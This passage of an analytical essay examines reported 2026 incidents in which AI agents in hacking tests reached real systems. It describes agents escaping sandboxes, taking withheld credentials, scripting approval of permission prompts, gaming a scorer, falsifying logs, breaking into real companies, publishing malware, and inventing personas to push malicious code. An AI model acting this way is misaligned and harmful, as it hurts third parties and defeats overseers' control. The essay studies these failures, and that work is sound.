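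Measured misbehaviour has fallen as well, at least in Anthropic's models. In a simulated test designed to tempt models into destructive shortcuts, Mythos Preview took one 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model compared. It also showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as Opus 4.6. However, when outside testers started it partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, it continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

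Even the favourable results are modest compared with the growth in autonomy. If a model misbehaves half as often per hour but works twice as many hours, the number of incidents stays the same. Claude Code's working time nearly doubled in three months. Caps on use would preserve more of the benefit of better behaviour.

Such caps reduce productivity. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes partly from informal polls and may be much too high, but people who believe it will be reluctant to give up their agents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's development was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slower pace and the company prepared to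 list its shares.

Developers do sometimes accept the cost. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* counts the delay of Mythos among several decisions that cost the company a lot. But it also discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. OpenAI made both of its pauses after an incident. These pauses are good evidence that a developer can cut autonomy in response to a visible failure, but weaker evidence that it will do so in time to prevent one.

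### Access that nobody granted

Limiting access also works only if the model can't extend that access itself. Balesni and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system used internally by its developer disables the controls on it, or copies its weights to servers it controls, to gain autonomy. The system would then have access that nobody had given it and that would be hard to revoke.

Milder versions of this have already happened. Early versions of Mythos Preview obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One started a second agent and wrote a script to approve that agent's permission request in the user's place, so the approval prompt no longer guaranteed that a person had approved anything. Anthropic believes the models were only trying to finish their tasks, and most attempts to get around restrictions were unsubtle and often failed.

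Access can also widen by mistake. Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents that MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) traces to an error in a third party's test environment. Anthropic hadn't chosen to give the models that access, and couldn't withdraw it until someone noticed.

Restricting a model's access still relies partly on the model being unable to get around the restrictions. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or faulty settings, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

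## What limited the damage when agents reached real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI soon disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations.

These incidents come closer than any earlier ones to the first counterfactual test, which is to see what the same model would do without the safeguards. All three organisations had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. At Anthropic and AISI, the agents also had an open internet connection. The models did some harm in these conditions, which leaves the question of why they didn't do more.

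### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

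OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts.

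The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the hidden strings, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one of these programs, they had administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. But *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear connected to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

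Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system that sifts security logs flagged the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure, so its monitoring did nothing to limit the damage at Hugging Face.

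Hugging Face's response came late too. The attack had already lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know which. The agents had also found nothing in Hugging Face's systems that would help them fool the scorer. The shutdown and the failed search may have done more to end the attack than any safeguard did.

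Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. But they stopped short of destruction. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

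The agents showed restraint, under the definition used earlier, by not attempting something worse, but this kind of restraint is fragile. Deleting data would not have helped them cheat on ExploitGym. Their conduct in the rest of the attack gives little reason to think they would have refused to do it if they had expected it to raise their scores.

### From failure to success in 18 days

OpenAI had avoided an earlier version of the same problem because its agent was not capable enough. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to force its way onto the internet to finish an impossible task, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same kind of attack, partly by using information that agents had left for one another. Even if OpenAI had noticed the failed attempt at once, it would have had less than three weeks to act.

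The agents were probably becoming more inclined to probe their environment, as well as more skilled. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for tampering with their environment to get around a missing tool. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that led to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent.

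Another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents were so active that an internal software service stopped working, and OpenAI discovered they had taken administrator control of it. The company replaced the service, which erased the message board. It also blocked the weakness the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had built a new board by the next day.

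Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. A separate AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, already knowing what the agents had done. Even if the results hold up, these safeguards were missing in July,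 when the agents defeated the network isolation that was in place.

### Real companies in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes break-ins at three organisations by three different models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

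In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but kept going.

Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

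If the package had kept reaching systems at the same rate, a full day on PyPI would have brought the number affected to 360. The total might have been much lower, because automated scanners examine new packages early and may account for many of the 15 affected systems. Either way, a third party's safeguard ended the exposure, and Anthropic didn't know the package existed.

Mythos 5 failed several times to open an account on the registry before it found a way that worked. Nobody was watching the run, so the failures only delayed it. This is the situation described earlier, in which overseers catch none of the failures and an agent makes up for limited capability by trying repeatedly.

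In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. This is the clearest case of restraint in the series, although it came after the break-in.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic was able to contact had noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. SecurityWeek reports that in a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January, and that Anthropic found it only in August because its first review had missed a batch of transcripts. A further scan found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

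According to Anthropic, the first three break-ins required only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A much less capable model might have broken in too, so limited capability could hardly have been these organisations' main protection. They had been safe from these models because the models normally had no connection to them.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think the targets were simulated. It was cautiously optimistic because the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

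Accurate instructions should lead to more restraint next time if the models were simply misinformed, but they may do less for a model that reasons its way out of inconvenient facts, as Mythos 5 did. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026.

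### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

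In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

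On 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data transfers and stopped all the runs within an hour. The agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so containment took about three days from the first action.

AISI found no real-world harm from any of this. Its case resembles the partial firewall, because the maintainer's review stopped the code and the agent wasn't persuasive enough to get past it. AISI similarly judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

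AISI had also relied on an inability argument that became outdated. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The exercise provides limited evidence about ordinary use for two reasons. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also broke the rules when the instructions were sound. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

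### The cases compared

In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, so its response can't have limited the harm during those two months.

The table shows how each case scores on the two counterfactual tests. Most of the agents did some harm, so the question in each test is now whether there would have been more harm. "Safeguards" means those that were working at the time, including third parties' safeguards. The more capable model is again assumed to be as inclined to misbehave as the original.

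| Case | Harm done | More harm from the same model without the safeguards? | More harm from a more capable model with the same safeguards? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Credentials, private code and some data taken | Probably some, since a few agents were still active when they lost access | Unknown; it could have got deeper but might have had no use for the access | Narrow aims, an unexplained shutdown, Hugging Face's response |
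| Opus 4.7, real company with the fictional name | Credentials taken, live database entered | No; no safeguard intervened | Unknown | Narrow aims |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | 15 systems ran it; one company's credentials stolen | Yes, through longer exposure | Probably | Removal by PyPI, narrow aims |
| Anthropic's research model | One application breached | No; the model stopped itself | No, if it stopped at the same point | Restraint |
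| Early Opus 4.6, January | One system breached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI, 19 actions | None found | Probably | Probably | Human review, and deception that wasn't good enough |
| Medicare portal, June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but not a prompt response by OpenAI |

Limited capability did not stop agents from causing small harms in 2026. They stole credentials, entered live databases and ran malicious code on strangers' machines. AISI's row is the only one in which an agent's lack of skill clearly helped prevent an attempted harm.

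The agents' aims and third parties' defences are the most common limits in the table's last column. Developers' own safeguards almost never appear there, partly because the developers had switched many of them off. The table therefore provides little evidence of how well those safeguards work in ordinary products. It is better evidence about testing, where developers run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

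The reported cases are also a selected sample, because a company that hasn't searched its transcripts has no incidents to report. Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them, and its first search missed one.

### Does inability explain why nothing worse happened?

Two kinds of worse outcome need separate explanations for why they did not happen: large, immediate damage, such as deleting Hugging Face's data, and lasting harm, such as a group of agents that survives attempts to shut it down.

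The agents at Hugging Face could probably have done a lot of immediate damage. They had shown that they could change parts of its computing infrastructure, and destroying data takes less skill than breaking in did. The best explanation for why they didn't is that they had no reason to. It is unknown whether they would have done worse with a different goal. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out of their investigation.

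Inability is a more plausible explanation for the absence of lasting harm. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet by copying itself from machine to machine. OpenAI's agents took over machines at Hugging Face, but the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers. The attack did not sustain its own spread as the worm did, and most of it stopped when those runs stopped.

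OpenAI's response is consistent with METR's judgement in May that a large rogue deployment wouldn't survive a high-priority effort to end it. In the first hours of 20 July, after the alert about its own infrastructure, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported having shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July. This wasn't a hard test of METR's judgement, though, because the agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark and had little reason to prepare for a shutdown. Anthropic also reports that none of its models copied itself out during the incidents. If no agent tried to escape, these outcomes don't show that agents couldn't.

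An unauthorised project can continue even if every agent in it is easy to stop. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the internal software service. AISI's later agents similarly reused abandoned accounts. The message board came back within days of OpenAI erasing it, probably because the models had learned the habit in training.

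Groups of agents may also be more capable than tests of single agents suggest. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have done alone. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks in order to gather information for the rest. At Hugging Face, one agent found working credentials and later a way to extract data, another confirmed the method, and hundreds then joined in.

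A simple calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system, and that one success is enough for all of them. If their chances are independent, the group gets in with probability

$$1-(1-0.005)^{700}\approx 97\%$$

Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real advantage would be smaller. But a developer who tested one agent would see it fail 199 times out of 200 and might conclude the system was safe.

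The best remaining evidence that agents lacked ability concerns stealth, and it has weakened since the spring. METR's earlier catalogue included no agent that had erased evidence from its logs. In July, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, so that a command appeared to produce something it hadn't. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they warn that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

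OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. AISI's agent tried to deceive people but failed. Neither case shows that a model could hide a large operation from a determined investigator. So the agents' limited ability probably still helps explain why there was no lasting harm, but their narrow aims would explain it equally well.

### Defences in the surrounding world

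Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that safety depends mainly on how people use AI and on the systems around it, so it doesn't require models to stay weak. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a filter in the recipient's inbox may be a better defence than a change to the model. They recommend building resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

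The incidents give this argument some support. PyPI removed a malicious package written by an agent whose developer didn't know about the package. A maintainer rejected code that an agent had gone to great lengths to promote. Hugging Face detected an attack by hundreds of agents and used AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. No one in these cases had prepared for the particular model involved.

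These defences faced clumsy attackers. OpenAI's agents made a lot of noise and were mainly looking for clues about a scorer, not for ways to do damage. Much of what Anthropic's models did rested on the assumption that their targets weren't real. A quieter attacker with a reason to cause damage would have had about two days inside Hugging Face over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

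Human vigilance is also weaker than one success makes it look. If each maintainer has a 5% chance of approving a well-disguised piece of malicious code, an agent that approaches one maintainer will usually fail, but an agent that approaches 30 equally careful maintainers has a 79% chance of getting through at least once. That isn't the probability of serious harm, because someone might still catch the code later, and resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense includes those later chances.

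Defenders can improve too, and the incidents prompted repairs. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, and AISI is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. But a developer can put a new model into thousands of tests within days, while ordinary organisations may leave a weak password in place for years. OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of agents more sophisticated than its own, and calls attacks by such groups a credible near-term threat.

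Defenders may not have equal access to AI either. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. Safeguards built into models can hinder the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

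The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Outside defences can limit the damage a strong model does, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but how strong they must be depends on the attacker. AISI's maintainer was a sufficient defence against Mythos 5 on that occasion. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into are a harder case for the resilience argument, because their defences failed against basic techniques. The two that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.
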